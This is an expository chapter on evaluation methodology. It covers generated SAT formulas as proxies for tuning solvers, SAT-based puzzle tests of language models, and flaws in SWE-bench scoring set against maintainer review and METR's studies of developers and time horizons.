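They measured performance with PAR10, an average running time that counts each unsolved formula as ten times the time limit. The limit in the final tests was 15 minutes, so each unsolved formula counted as 9,000 seconds.

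### Four generators and three industrial targets

Bayless and colleagues tested two clause-learning solvers, Lingeling and Spear, which have roughly 10¹⁷ and 10⁴⁶ possible combinations of settings. They tuned each solver with two configurators: ParamILS, which uses local search, and SMAC, which builds a statistical model to guide its search. For each training set, a configurator made ten runs of two processor-days each, and the researchers kept the settings that did best on that set.

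Four of the training sets came from generators. One of them, random 3-SAT, served as a control. The power-law formulas came from the generator that draws both variable frequencies and clause lengths from power laws. The Circuit-Fuzz formulas came from a tool that builds random circuits to expose bugs in solvers. Most of its formulas are trivial, so Bayless and colleagues generated 10,000 and discarded those that Lingeling solved in under a second, which left 387. The Ensemble formulas encode the problem of finding an efficient circuit that computes several random functions at once.

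The targets were hardware verification formulas from IBM, software verification formulas, and the mixed industrial formulas from the 2008 SAT Race competition. For comparison, the configurators also tuned the solvers on separate real formulas for each target.

After ParamILS tuned Lingeling on random 3-SAT, the solver averaged 182.8 seconds per formula on hardware verification, with each unsolved formula counted as 9,000 seconds. The best known average was 7.9 seconds, so Q, the best known average divided by the solver's average, was 7.9 / 182.8 = 0.043. Five of the 291 formulas remained unsolved, and they account for about 155 of the 182.8 seconds (5 × 9,000 / 291). Tuning on the Ensemble formulas gave an average of 10.3 seconds and a Q of 0.766.

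The table gives the Q-scores for Lingeling, with ParamILS first and SMAC second.

| Tuned on | Hardware verification | Software verification | SAT Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT | 0.043 / 0.065 | 0.005 / 0.005 | 0.175 / 0.183 |
| Power-law | 0.095 / 0.100 | 0.005 / 0.090 | 0.209 / 0.273 |
| Circuit-Fuzz | 0.175 / 0.053 | 0.132 / 0.932 | 0.437 / 0.215 |
| Ensemble | 0.766 / 0.177 | 0.079 / 0.073 | 0.562 / 0.551 |
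| Real hardware verification | 1.000 / 0.720 | 0.078 / 0.158 | 0.621 / 0.471 |
| Real software verification | 0.095 / 0.100 | 0.879 / 1.000 | 0.217 / 0.327 |
| Real SAT Race qualifying | 0.624 / 0.178 | 0.203 / 0.177 | 1.000 / 0.439 |
| Nothing (default settings) | 0.724 | 0.054 | 0.624 |

The 0.766 for Ensemble is far above 0.043 but only slightly above the 0.724 that Lingeling scored on hardware verification with its default settings. Bayless and colleagues called the Ensemble formulas moderately effective proxies for the SAT Race because they gave more than half of the best known performance in three of four cases. In three of the four, though, the solver would have done better with its default settings.

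The pattern is similar for the other generators. Across all 48 combinations of generator, solver, configurator and target, tuning on generated formulas beat the default settings in 11. The defaults are hard to beat, especially for Lingeling, whose developer had already optimised it heavily for formulas like those in the SAT Race. A new solver has no such settings, so its developer might still gain from a proxy with a Q of 0.5.

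### Formulas that are too easy to tune on

The power-law formulas, which were built to look industrial, did worse than random 3-SAT in 7 of 12 cases, including all six with Spear. In the other five, all with Lingeling, they were ahead by less than 0.1 and still did not do well. This is strong evidence that they are poor proxies, but weaker evidence that they are worse than random formulas in general.

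Power-law formulas had passed their designers' test, in which MiniSat beat satz and March. Bayless and colleagues found that MiniSat won because the formulas were trivial for it. It typically solved them after fewer than 100 conflicts, whereas an industrial formula of medium difficulty takes tens or hundreds of thousands. Spear and Lingeling solved each of thousands of power-law formulas within ten seconds. Making the formulas ten times larger did not make them substantially harder.

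Easy formulas are poor for tuning a solver because many settings only matter in a long search. Li, Chen and colleagues provided an example when they tested *HardSATGEN*. They tuned the solver CaDiCaL for a company's circuit-checking formulas, which took 62 seconds on average with the default settings. Five of the generated training sets consisted of formulas that CaDiCaL solved in about 0.03 seconds. After tuning on these, it took 149 to 160 seconds on the company's formulas. One setting controls the interval between deletions of learned clauses. Its default was 300, but tuning on the easy formulas raised it to between 210,000 and 955,000. A solver that finishes in 0.03 seconds learns few clauses, so the configurator presumably had no basis for choosing one value over another.

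Tuning on easy formulas can also help. Li, Chen and colleagues found that it made another solver, Glucose, 3% to 9% faster on formulas from a solver competition. They chose among only 49 combinations of two settings, all within a sensible range, so even an arbitrary choice could not have slowed Glucose much. With CaDiCaL, by contrast, one setting could go as high as two billion.

### Real formulas from the wrong source

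Realistic sets were also poor substitutes for one another. Lingeling tuned on real software verification formulas scored 0.095 on hardware verification with ParamILS, the same as when it was tuned on power-law formulas. Spear tuned on the software verification formulas scored only 0.045 with ParamILS and 0.029 with SMAC. It did better on hardware verification when tuned on random 3-SAT formulas, scoring 0.265 and 0.199.

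Tuning on hardware verification formulas worked much better for the SAT Race, with scores between 0.471 and 0.687 across the two solvers and configurators. This is partly because the SAT Race formulas came from several sources, including hardware verification. A set of real formulas is a good proxy only for targets that make similar demands on the solver, and readers cannot tell from the label "industrial" which targets those are.

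### Limits of the score

A Q-score depends on the configurator as well as the formulas. Ensemble scored 0.766 on hardware verification when ParamILS tuned Lingeling and 0.177 when SMAC did. Circuit-Fuzz scored 0.132 on software verification with ParamILS and 0.932 with SMAC. Bayless and colleagues regarded such inconsistencies as rare, but the only two scores above 0.75 came from these two cases. Neither generator repeated its high score with the other configurator or with Spear.

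Q can depend heavily on the configurator's search, as the scores of sets from the target's own source show. Lingeling tuned by SMAC on hardware verification formulas scored 0.720 on other hardware verification formulas, slightly less than with its default settings. An excellent proxy could therefore score about 0.7 because of an unlucky search. A single failure can also change Q greatly. Lingeling tuned by ParamILS on random 3-SAT failed to solve one of 302 software verification formulas, and that failure accounts for about 30 of its 32.3 seconds. If it had solved the formula just within the time limit, its Q would have been about 0.03 instead of 0.005.

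The reference solver matters too, because different solvers struggle with different instances. In *Hard Instances on Demand*, Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) used an optimiser to search separately for the scheduling problems that would take each of two solvers longest, and the hardest problems it found for each differed in structure. Bayless and colleagues hoped that a set's score for one solver would carry over to others that are not too different, so that developers would not have to recalculate it. Their results support this more for the worst proxies than for the best ones.

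They also left out target formulas that a solver could not solve with any of the settings they tried. Otherwise, adding formulas that the solver cannot solve would push Q towards 1. Suppose the hardware verification set had contained 100 more formulas that Lingeling could never solve. Each would add 9,000 seconds to both totals, so the averages would be about 2,308 and 2,438 seconds, and the Q of random 3-SAT would rise from 0.043 to 0.95. But without such formulas, the score does not cover the hardest part of the target. For the SAT Race, only 93 of 100 formulas remained for Lingeling and 78 for Spear, so the two solvers' scores are not based on the same formulas.

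Finally, Q requires some target data, just as a forecast of a language model's behaviour has to be checked against production traffic. A proxy is still useful because evaluating a few settings takes far fewer runs than searching for them. The target formulas used for the score must be separate from any used for tuning, since a configurator can find settings that suit only the formulas it was tuned on. Choosing the instances more carefully may reduce the number of runs further. Anastacio, Matricon and Hoos (2026), in *Instance Selection Methods in Automated Algorithm Configuration*, build on earlier findings that a strategic choice of instances speeds up the comparison of two algorithms.

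Some kinds of problem have no public target data. Singla, Pareek and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write hard optimisation problems. In *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback*, they report that these problems can help tune a solver for problem types that public libraries lack. Without real problems of those types, nobody can calculate a Q-score to check whether the tuning helps in practice.

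### Rank correlation and sign agreement

Testers also compare test sets in two simpler ways. Rank correlation measures whether several systems come in the same order on both sets. With *n* systems and no ties, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Rank correlation is 1 when the two test sets produce identical orders and −1 when they produce opposite ones. Sign agreement is the share of components that help performance on both sets or hurt it on both.

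In the invented example below, a developer has a basic solver and can add one of four components, A to D. The first five rows give running times in seconds. For Q, the developer adds whichever component is fastest on the proxy.

| | Target | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 | Proxy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic solver | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| With A | 20 | 45 | 30 | 10 |
| With B | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| With C | 70 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
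| With D | 90 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Rank correlation with target | | 0 | **0.8** | 0 |
| Signs that agree | | **4 of 4** | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Q | | 0.22 | 0.33 | **1** |

Each proxy is the best by one measure. Proxy 1 correctly shows that all four components help, but it leads the developer to choose D, which helps least on the target. Proxy 2 ranks the components in nearly the right order, but its one mistake is at the top, so the developer chooses B, which takes three times as long as A. Proxy 3 leads to the best choice, but a developer who relied on it would also wrongly conclude that B, C and D are harmful.

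Which measure to use depends on the decision. Q suits someone who will pick one configuration and use it. Sign agreement suits a developer deciding which components deserve more work, but it ignores the size of the effects. A component that saves 1% on one set and 95% on the other counts as agreement. Rank correlation suits someone ranking systems, but it depends on which systems are included. Adding a few that do badly on both sets raises the correlation without making the proxy better at distinguishing the best ones.

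Real test sets show the same kind of disagreement. *G2SAT* compared six solvers on real formulas and on four generated sets, including its own and one from the Community Attachment model. All six solvers ranked in the same order on the Community Attachment formulas as on the real ones, but the top three ranked in a different order on G2SAT's formulas. However, tuning Glucose on G2SAT's formulas made it 18% faster on 22 other real formulas than tuning it on the ten original ones did, while tuning it on the Community Attachment formulas made it only 2% faster. The tuning experiment had only 15 combinations of settings to choose from, so one lucky choice could account for much of the difference.

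On the circuit-checking formulas that Li, Chen and colleagues used, Community Attachment again reproduced the average order of three solvers, but the order was right on only 37.5% of the individual formulas. Tuning CaDiCaL on Community Attachment's formulas slowed it by 7%.

*W2SAT* (2023) compared all the settings instead of only the best ones. It took six real formulas, generated 100 imitations of each, and ran Glucose on both with 25 combinations of settings. The imitations closely matched the originals in their graph statistics, but their running times did not correlate significantly with those of the originals. Glucose solved most of the imitations in about 0.01 seconds. *W2SAT* also reports that Garzón, Mesejo and Giráldez-Cru (2022), in *On the Performance of Deep Generative Models of Realistic SAT Instances*, found that tuning on G2SAT's formulas worked only in selected cases.

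## Generated puzzles as tests of language models

Language models, unlike solvers, can memorize test problems during training. Developers train these models on much of the public web, which includes many benchmarks and their answers. A benchmark is contaminated if the training data contain its problems or close copies of them. A model can then score well by using memorized answers. Outsiders usually cannot check for contamination because AI companies rarely publish their training data.

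Generating new puzzles avoids testing a language model on ones it has already seen. With ten variables, there are 960 possible three-literal clauses and about 10⁷⁵ different formulas of 43 clauses, so a model has almost certainly never seen the one a tester generates. The tester also controls the difficulty and can get the correct answer from a solver, so nobody has to mark the results by hand.

Once the tester publishes the generated puzzles, later models can train on them, so the puzzles no longer protect against memorized answers. A new puzzle may also be of a familiar kind, and practice on one kind can raise a model's score without improving much else.

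### Formulas as menus and stories

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, tested GPT-4 and other models on random 3-SAT formulas with up to ten variables. One version presented the formula as a restaurant order, in which each variable was a dish and each clause was a guest who was satisfied if the order included a dish they liked or left out one they disliked. The model had to satisfy every guest or report that this was impossible. On the formulas that are hardest for solvers, GPT-4 was right only about 10% of the time, although ten variables allow just 1,024 assignments. Hazra and colleagues concluded that language models were "incapable of performing true reasoning".

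Eight months later, in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025), the same researchers reported that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models again scored about 10% on the hard formulas, but DeepSeek R1 did better on those than the others did on easy ones. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Its working showed it searching and backtracking after contradictions, with slips such as considering only 47 of 48 clauses. Hazra and colleagues wrote that R1 "shows signs of having learned the underlying reasoning". The 2024 experiments had measured particular models, so the conclusion about language models in general did not follow.

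*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turned formulas into 2,100 short stories. In one, three musicians decide whether to play jazz, rock, both or neither, and each clause is a condition such as "Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz". A language model wrote the stories, and a solver checked that translating them back into formulas gave the same answer. The best model, o4-mini, was right on 89.4% of the puzzles, but on only 65.0% of the unsatisfiable ones with more than 30 clauses.

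Some models answered "satisfiable" to most puzzles, whether or not a solution existed. On the hardest third of the difficulty scale, GPT-4o was right about 81.1% of the satisfiable puzzles and 18.9% of the unsatisfiable ones, an average of 50%, which is no better than random guessing. Models also sometimes answered "satisfiable" correctly without finding a solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered correctly on 83.0% of the satisfiable puzzles, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, found a valid solution in its working for only 46.1%.

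Newer models do better on SATBench. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) tested several on 525 of its puzzles and trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the other 1,575, rewarding it for translating each puzzle correctly and passing it to a solver. They then tested the trained model on Enigmata, a collection of other puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes, and on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

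| | SATBench | Enigmata | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.0% | 70.9% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.0% | 72.5% | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 14.1% | 33.9% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training | 97.2% | 59.9% | 88.3% |

The untrained Qwen model scored 14.1% on SATBench, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, because fewer than a fifth of its responses contained an answer in the required format. The score is therefore a poor measure of the model's reasoning, and the same model scored 86.7% on competition mathematics.

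After training, the small model beat Claude Sonnet 5 on SATBench. The 525 test puzzles were not in its training data, but it had trained on puzzles from the same generator. On the other puzzles it improved a good deal but still finished 12.6 percentage points behind Claude Sonnet 5. On AIME it gained four correct answers in 240 attempts. Testing a model on new puzzles from a generator used in its training therefore rules out memorised answers, but not specialised practice, as the reason for a high score.

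Scores this high also depend on the quality of the puzzles. Wei and colleagues checked 100 examples by hand and found translation errors in about 3%. One story reversed a condition in the original clause, so that Dr Brown was assigned project 1 if she was *not* assigned project 0, rather than if she was. Such errors may not change the answer, but they make small differences between models that score above 90% hard to interpret.

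### What a dip near the halfway point shows

Language models, like many solvers, tend to do worst on random 3-SAT near the point where half the instances are satisfiable. Each clause rules out one assignment in eight, so a random assignment satisfies 20 clauses with probability (7/8)²⁰, or about 7%, and 43 clauses with probability 0.3%. With few clauses, a model can often succeed by guessing an assignment and correcting it a little. With very many clauses, "unsatisfiable" is almost always the right answer. In between, the model has to search because neither shortcut is reliable.

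A dip in accuracy there is good evidence that the model does not carry out a complete search. It is weaker evidence that the model does no reasoning on the easier formulas, because conventional solvers also exploit whatever makes a formula easy, and a perfect solver that had to stop after a fixed number of steps would show the same dip.

A model's accuracy curve also depends on which answer it gives by default. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, which used larger formulas of 75 variables, most models were almost always right at 3.5 clauses per variable and almost always wrong at 5 or more. They answered "satisfiable" nearly every time, so their accuracy followed the share of satisfiable formulas. GPT-4's accuracy on the ten-variable formulas had recovered at high ratios, where it recognised unsatisfiable formulas better than the other models did.

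*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* tests whether a model is reasoning or giving a habitual answer by pairing each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one that differs by a single edit, such as adding or removing one "not". A model gets credit only if it is right about both. Always answering "satisfiable" gives 50% accuracy on individual formulas but gets no pairs right, and random guessing gets 25% of pairs right on average.

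With 25 variables, GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right, while models without extended reasoning mostly got under 20%. With 50 variables, GPT-5 scored 35%, but only about 20% of its runs finished before the time limit. The 35% must exclude unfinished runs, since it is higher than the share that finished. It reflects the time limit more than GPT-5's reasoning, and it is based on at most 14 pairs if the test had the usual 70.

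Language models can fail on long formulas even when solving them requires no search. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) used 2-SAT, in which every clause has at most two literals. Each clause is equivalent to a pair of "if–then" statements, and a program can quickly determine whether the formula is satisfiable by following them. In one family of unsatisfiable formulas, a chain of these statements leads from A to "not A" and back to A. As these formulas grew from 5 clauses to 100, accuracy fell from 100% to 76.7% for the open model Qwen3-Next and from 91.7% to 40.0% for GPT-OSS. The models may have failed to follow the whole chain or defaulted to answering "satisfiable". Either problem would also lower their scores on 3-SAT, so errors on 3-SAT are not always caused by poor search.

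*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* argues that these scores nevertheless matter for practical tasks. Many scheduling and packing problems can be written as formulas, and a model that works by translating them can succeed at most as often as it solves the resulting formulas. The argument is sound for the formulas those tasks produce, but random formulas lack the community structure of industrial ones and their variables that appear in many clauses. A model's score on random formulas therefore does not limit how well it can do on real timetables.

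The paper also tested the argument by converting its formulas into packing problems and into problems about covering every link in a network. Most models gave the same answer to both versions more than 80% of the time. This consistency doesn't show that the models solved the problems, because a model that always answers "yes" would also be consistent. The converted problems also keep the structure of the random formulas, so they cannot show how well the models do on problems from a warehouse or a school.

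Other kinds of reasoning may be even further removed from solving generated puzzles. Researchers had long conjectured that, for every clause length, random formulas switch sharply from satisfiable to unsatisfiable at a fixed ratio of clauses to variables. Carenini proved this in 2026, and an internal OpenAI model produced a proof soon afterwards, as Gamarnik (2026) recounts in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*. The tests above did not include that model, so its proof does not contradict their results. But proving a theorem about random formulas is clearly a different ability from working out by hand whether one of them is satisfiable, in people as well as in models.

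### Small changes to existing problems

Testers who want more realistic questions can vary existing ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) started from GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic word problems. It turned the questions into templates so that a program could change the names and numbers without changing the solution method. The models of the time scored lower when only the numbers changed, and much lower when the question included an irrelevant remark.

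A drop of this kind suggests that a model relied partly on having seen the original questions, but new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. Logical formulas allow a cleaner comparison. Es-sebbani and colleagues reordered the clauses, renamed the variables and added irrelevant clauses. Reordering and renaming do not change the difficulty of the logical problem, so any change in a model's answers comes from the presentation.

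A good test by variation needs both changes that should alter the answer and changes that should not. A model that answers "satisfiable" to every puzzle gives the same answer when the tester reorders the clauses. Matched pairs reveal this failure because the two puzzles differ by one small edit that reverses the correct answer.

A test also needs to ask for the solution itself where one exists. Es-sebbani and colleagues gave a Llama model with 70 billion parameters 60 satisfiable formulas from one family, each with ten clauses. The model correctly answered "satisfiable" every time but gave a working assignment for only one formula (1.7%).

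### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without extended working, such as DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3. They used four kinds of puzzle that they could enlarge step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

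On small puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that extended reasoning delays this collapse but does not prevent it, and that both kinds of model face the same fundamental limitations.

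*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared the same month, and its acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argues that the original paper's results "do not support claims about fundamental reasoning limitations", because the tests penalised models for things other than poor reasoning.

One objection is that some of the puzzles had no solution. If the boat holds three, River Crossing can be solved with up to five pairs but not with six or more. A program that only checks whether the listed crossings reach the far bank gives zero to a model that correctly says the puzzle is impossible. The results for the impossible puzzles should therefore be thrown out. The objection does not apply to the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution.

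The Tower of Hanoi can require an answer too long for a model to write out. With *n* disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. If writing down a move takes ten tokens, a model that can write 64,000 tokens can give the full solution for 12 disks but not for 13. It would then score zero on 13 disks whether or not it knew the method.

A model's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi can also collapse well before the model reaches its output limit. Suppose the model gets each move right with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, and one wrong move fails the puzzle. Puzzles with 7 disks take 127 moves, so the model solves 0.999¹²⁷, or 88%, of them. It solves 36% of puzzles with 10 disks and under 2% with 12. A constant error rate per move can therefore produce a sharp drop in accuracy that looks like a sudden loss of ability.

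The objection about length therefore means that a collapse need not reflect a limit on reasoning. The tests still show that models often cannot write out a thousand steps without a mistake, which matters for any long task where nobody checks the intermediate steps.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* points out that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks takes 31 moves, but it is easier than River Crossing with three pairs and a boat for two, which takes only 11 crossings. A simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing requires the solver to search for the moves.

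Another reply is that people can let a model write and run a program. A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is a few lines long for any number of disks. This is a good answer to the claim that the puzzles show an assistant with such tools could not solve them. Hazra and colleagues had already found in 2024 that models did considerably better on 3-SAT when they only translated the problem and MiniSat solved it. But Shojaee and colleagues set out to measure what a model can do unaided, and this reply does not address that.

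Tools also leave the model to translate each puzzle into a formula. When Sun and Meel trained the Qwen model without a reward for accurate translation, it gave the right answer on 91.2% of the SATBench puzzles, but only 80.6% of the formulas it passed to the solver matched the puzzle. Each puzzle has only two possible answers, so the solver can return the right one by chance even when the formula is wrong. An assistant that plans a timetable from the wrong constraints is unlikely to produce a correct timetable by chance.

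### Finding a sentence and understanding a document

Tests on long documents allow a direct comparison between artificial and realistic tasks. In the best-known artificial test, "needle in a haystack", the tester hides a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asks the model to repeat it. The tester chooses the length of the text and the position of the sentence, and knows the right answer.

*HELMET* (2024) compared needle tests with more realistic tasks, including answering questions about long documents and summarising them. It found that needle tests did not reliably predict performance on the realistic tasks. Most models could find the needle, so the tests could not separate models that summarise well from those that summarise badly. The power-law formulas that Spear and Lingeling solved within seconds were weak proxies for the same reason.

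Making the needle harder to find would spread out the scores, but the task would still differ from summarising a report. To write a summary, a model has to decide which of several hundred sentences matter and how they fit together, whereas the needle question tells it what to look for. *HELMET* also found that scores on different kinds of realistic task correlated only weakly, so a tester who replaces the needle with summaries may still learn little about how well a model answers questions, just as real software formulas were a poor proxy for hardware ones.

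The needle test remains useful for ruling models out, because a model that cannot find a plainly stated sentence in a 300-page contract will not reliably answer questions that depend on it. Passing shows only that the model can find such a sentence.

### When a puzzle is the better test

A system can solve one kind of puzzle very well and be able to do little else. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) trained a network with only about 800,000 parameters on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles. The network solved all but about one in 8,000 of the test puzzles, but nobody would expect it to plan a timetable from a written description. A language model's success on Sudoku is likewise poor evidence that it can plan, unless other tests show that models that do well at Sudoku also tend to plan well.

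A failure can be more informative than a success, provided that the puzzle was solvable, the answer fitted within the output limit and the marking was fair. If a company claims that its model checks logical conditions reliably, a few dozen failures on short formulas are enough to refute the claim, even if users never pose such formulas. But the puzzles cannot measure how often users will run into the problem.

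Puzzles are also better than real tasks at isolating one ability. Es-sebbani and colleagues built formulas from two independent halves and one clause connecting them, then moved that clause to different places in the list of clauses. The logic stays the same, so a model that does worse when the clause comes late has trouble revising its earlier conclusions. Real documents also contain late information that changes earlier conclusions, but they differ in so many other ways that a tester could rarely be sure why a model did worse.

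The same control lets testers compare levels of difficulty. A tester can double the number of clauses while keeping the wording, answer format and balance of right answers fixed, and see where each model starts to fail. Harder real tasks, by contrast, also tend to be longer, vaguer and about different subjects. The results still apply only to that kind of puzzle, and a reasoning model may start to fail only at a much higher level if it has more time.

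## Automatically scored benchmark tasks and real work

Testers who find puzzles too artificial can take tasks from work that people have already done. Programming suits this because many projects keep public records of the bugs users reported and the changes that fixed them. SWE-bench, released in 2023, turns these records into tasks and scores the answers automatically. The bugs are real, but a model's score also depends on which ones the benchmark includes, how much information the model gets, and what the scoring checks.

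### From a project's history to a score

SWE-bench draws on 12 open-source projects in the programming language Python. Users of such a project report faults as "issues". A developer then writes a patch, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how an issue becomes a task:

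1. The testers choose an issue that a merged patch has already resolved.
2. They restore the code to its state before that patch.
3. The model receives the old code and the text of the issue, and writes its own patch.
4. The testers run two sets of hidden tests on the new code. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the fault is gone. The second set passes both before and after the original patch, so a failure there means that the model has broken something else.

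The model gets credit only if every test passes. The developers who fixed the fault also wrote the tests, so the tests suit their patch, and a patch that fixes the same fault in a different way may fail them.

Many of the original tasks were unfair for this reason or because the issue was too vague. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The review made the scores more trustworthy, but it also removed vague issues, which are common in real work. This helps explain why *RealSWE* found so few sparse requests in the benchmark.

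### Tests that reject correct patches

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the benchmark were responsible for the slow progress, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 82 of the problems (59.4%).

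In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details that the issue never mentioned. One issue was a request for a diagram-drawing tool to take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation" because the original patch happened to contain one, so a model that solved the problem without a function of that name failed.

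In 26 problems, the tests checked for things that the description left out. For example, one patch had fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the task described only one of them. Models often fixed that fault but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven problems had other flaws.

The figure of 59.4% applies only to the audited sample. Unfair tests make models fail, so a sample of problems that a model often failed will contain more unfair tests than the rest of the benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500. The 362 problems outside the sample may also have flaws, particularly tests that accept bad patches, which an audit of failures is unlikely to find.

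If no model could pass the flawed problems, scores could not exceed 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the whole six-month rise. Its reasoning on one of them mentioned a setting that the tests required but the issue did not, and correctly gave the approximate software version that introduced it. Contamination probably explains some of these successes.

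OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The highest pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark for flaws as well.

### Patches that pass the tests but that maintainers reject

Automatic tests can also be too lenient, because they check what a patch does and leave out much of what maintainers care about. METR is a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, which are models that can run commands and edit files by themselves over many steps. It compared automatic scores with human judgement in two studies.

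METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 issues from two large projects. The maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and judged none of them ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing patch.

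Fifteen patches is a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an agent had written them. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and 47 of the original human patches. METR did not tell them which patches people had written.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had originally merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with mergeable patches for 34% of the issues gets a corrected rate of 50%. The corrected rates were still on average 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some of these had only stylistic problems, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the fault.

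The correction is uncertain because the 68% is based on only 47 human patches. Its sampling error is about 13 points either way, so the corrected rate of 50% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the 68% too high and the models' corrected rates too low.

METR also had maintainers check 31 patches, from 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a patch worth merging for only one issue. OpenAI found 82 flawed problems, but it chose problems that a model kept failing and looked for tests that could reject a working patch. METR asked whether a maintainer would merge a particular patch, and many working patches do not meet that standard. The benchmark can therefore understate how often models fix a fault and still overstate how often they write a patch that maintainers want.

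### Tidy and messy tasks

Human review makes the scoring more realistic, but the tasks may still be tidier than ordinary work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, investigated how much this matters for METR's own tasks. They estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. They did so by fitting the curve

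P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as *h*. On this curve, a model with a horizon of one hour completes about 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

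Kwa and colleagues then rated all but the shortest tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation was novel, whether the environment changed while the agent worked, and whether an early mistake was irreversible. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 and none had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

Among tasks of the same length, each additional kind of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Near the middle of the curve, lengthening a task by about half has the same effect. If the trend continued to a task with 9 kinds of messiness, the success rate would be about 47 points lower than on the average task, but METR had no tasks messy enough to check this. The ratings may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers chose properties they expected to trouble the models of the time.

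Models improved no more slowly on the messier tasks than on the tidier ones. For tasks of under an hour, success rates in both groups rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. A time horizon may therefore overstate how well a model handles messy work but still fairly reflect how fast models are improving, at least over that period and within that range of messiness.

Time horizons also depend on whose working time they refer to. When Kwa and colleagues tried issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The models' success rates were close to what the contractors' times predicted, but lower than what the maintainers' times predicted. One issue, which required simple comments in ten files, took maintainers less than five minutes, but the models failed it in all 30 attempts. Maintainers who read that a model can do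 one-hour tasks will expect too much if they think of what they can do in an hour.

### A trial with experienced developers

METR also tested directly whether AI tools save such people time, in a randomised trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks between February and June 2025. The linguistics blog Language Log reprints the abstract in *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developers worked on mature projects in which they had five years of experience on average, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

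Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR found this surprising, partly because the best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The slowdown is easier to understand if many of the models' patches would have needed repairs before a maintainer accepted them.

The slowdown may not apply to later tools. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results the following February and warned that they were unreliable. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

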